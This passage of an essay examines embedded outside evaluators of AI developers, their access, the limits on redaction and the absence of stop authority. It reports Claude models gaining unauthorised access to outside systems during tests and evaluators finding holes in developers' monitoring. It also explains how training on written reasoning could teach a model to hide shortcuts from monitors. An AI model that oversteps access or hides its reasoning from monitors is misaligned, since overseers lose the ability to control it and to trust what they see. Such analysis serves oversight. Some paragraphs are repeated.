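None of the published terms gives an evaluator stop authority. They do let evaluators say what they could not examine. PwC's privacy assessments of Facebook disclosed such gaps much less clearly. Transluce will report what extra access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, treats this right to disclose limits as essential. The right has already proved useful. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Nightingale researchers cited in the article said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching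 a definitive finding, so readers know to be careful with a reassuring result.

The restriction on what Transluce can publish may matter most. Its staff will have six weeks with several models, including at least one that only OpenAI's employees use. If that model deceives its testers, Transluce can't tell the public, but it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, the directors' committee that oversees OpenAI's review stages.

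OpenAI has some reason to be cautious, since secrets could leak through any outsider with access. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models. METR believes no sensitive information was lost. But a fear of leaks doesn't explain why OpenAI approves each Transluce employee for conflicts of interest as well as for security. Mowshowitz also doubts that Goodfire's role is independent assessment, and compares it to contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

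### How far the evaluators resemble bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators station at the largest banks. The comparison fairly describes the daily work, because someone working on site can ask follow-up questions, look at the raw records and learn which documents the staff trust.

Outside evaluators at AI developers have less authority than bank examiners, who work for a government and can't be dismissed by the bank. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges, a newsletter writer, objects that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it. After JPMorgan's trading loss, the Federal Reserve and the OCC could order the bank to correct its controls, whereas METR can only publish a critical report and hope that someone acts on it.

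Gyges also doubts METR's independence and thinks it has too few staff. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR is at least less dependent on developers for money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

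Bank examiners have established measures to check, such as a bank's capital or the number of days on which its losses exceeded its value at risk (VaR). For AI, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Developers also rarely make standard claims that an outsider could verify or refute. Even with the legal power to attend every meeting, an AI examiner would still have to work out what counts as a pass.

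### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* of 2026 in August. The 186-page report covers February to July. In its section on misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. It argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. The report includes a review of this argument by Claude, which is not an independent reviewer.

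METR's review appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced employee-like access, and they did not have that access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. The case therefore tests what an outside reader adds, but it provides little evidence about the effect of working inside the developer.

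The evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on the safeguards and the training meant to make the models behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

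The difference in reasoning matters even though both sides reached the same rating. Limited capability offers less protection as models improve, so the August conclusion might not hold for the next model. If Anthropic had shown that its monitoring was good, an argument based on that monitoring might have held for longer.

Jurkovic and colleagues found gaps that the internal process had left. The examples came from Anthropic's own report, so its staff already knew about them, but the outsiders judged them more severely and told the public about them. They caught a problem in the company's argument, but there is no sign that this stopped or changed a model.

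A second METR review, of the section on AI speeding up AI research, found a similar difference between the public and private versions, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Its May review of the same section in the February report (METR, 2026) had found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion,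 and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

METR had much more access for the second August review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed staff about fifteen times. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, though anything from 1.3 to three times would not have surprised them.

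Readers can't check most of the reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas the terms it announced in October limit redactions to narrow categories. METR had started work two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. The next report should show whether Anthropic keeps to the narrower terms.

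### Faults that the developers had missed

Shorter, more practical exercises provide better evidence that outsiders find unknown faults. According to METR's list of updates, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities by March 2026. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and another from Redwood Research had also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring, with similar success. These exercises resemble the planted-fault test for ordinary review. They show that the monitoring had holes, but the number of holes found doesn't give a catch rate.

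Developers sometimes find faults while preparing for an outside review. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The tests were supposed to have no internet connection but were misconfigured. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents, but its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator.

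Anthropic then ran a first scan on about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no other incidents as serious. The fourth incident came to light without any analysis by METR. Similarly, the Australian firm discovered missing models when ASIC asked for a list. The January incident came to light after seven months, which is too late to count towards Anthropic's catch rate because the model had already entered somebody else's system.

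### Whether staff can speak to evaluators

Embedded evaluators learn much of what they know by talking to employees, who need to know what they are allowed to say. A dispute at OpenAI has made that less clear. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company later called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that it concerned safety or speaking out.

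The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems. The three wrote in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

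The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared. If it included secrets that METR didn't need, the company could reasonably dismiss them and still welcome scrutiny, but if METR needed it, the dismissals punished people for making the investigation work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. The remaining staff now have to guess what is allowed, and the safest choice is to say less. The researchers feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement, though nobody has measured the effect.

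Under OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo, Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against careless remarks and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether the public hears a warning that rests only on someone's memory. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

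Anthropic's encouragement to talk is more open as written, but its staff won't know what it covers in practice until one of them passes on something embarrassing. Either company could reduce the uncertainty by listing what employees may share without asking and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to the list.

### Faults that Anthropic disclosed itself

Developers also use their own reports to disclose faults. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, an automated filter. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic also revised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

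Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. A second admission in the report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, is that training had exposed this reasoning to grading "quite a lot".

Suppose a developer accidentally penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model could learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would see an apparent improvement. To discover the mistake, somebody would have to compare what the model did with what it wrote.

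Anthropic's August risk report contains comparable admissions. One, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, is that training had exposed models' reasoning to grading "quite a lot". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, an automated filter. Both companies disclosed faults they could have kept private.

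An embedded evaluator could search the training records for a misplaced penalty if its agreement covers the affected training run. METR's first assessment at OpenAI concentrates on a single run, so a mistake in any other run would be outside its scope, and OpenAI would have to find it.

### Access without stop authority

METR can publish its concerns, whereas OpenAI's testers in April 2025 could tell only their managers that something felt wrong. Publication gives a developer a reason to correct a misleading claim even if no rule requires it. But it is slow compared with how quickly a model that escapes a test environment can do damage, which may take only an afternoon. METR's two reviews of the August report covered models as they stood on 15 July and appeared 97 and 113 days after that date.

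Transluce has a more direct route to people who can act. It can take disagreements over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee's chair testified that it had twice asked for a model to be delayed. A serious finding could reach the committee before the public report comes out, but Transluce couldn't make the committee use its power.

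A developer could go further and let evaluators hold a model at its current stage for, say, three days while the directors hear their objection. Some false alarms would delay models needlessly. Managers might also treat the evaluators' silence as approval once they could hold a launch, and the evaluators would later have to assess a decision they had helped to make. The FTC considered a much stronger version for Meta, in which the privacy assessor could have held up every new product.

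A smaller step would be to require a named executive to answer each serious finding in writing within five working days, and to let the evaluator publish whether the executive did so. The evaluator still could not stop the model, but an executive who could would have to explain why it was still running.
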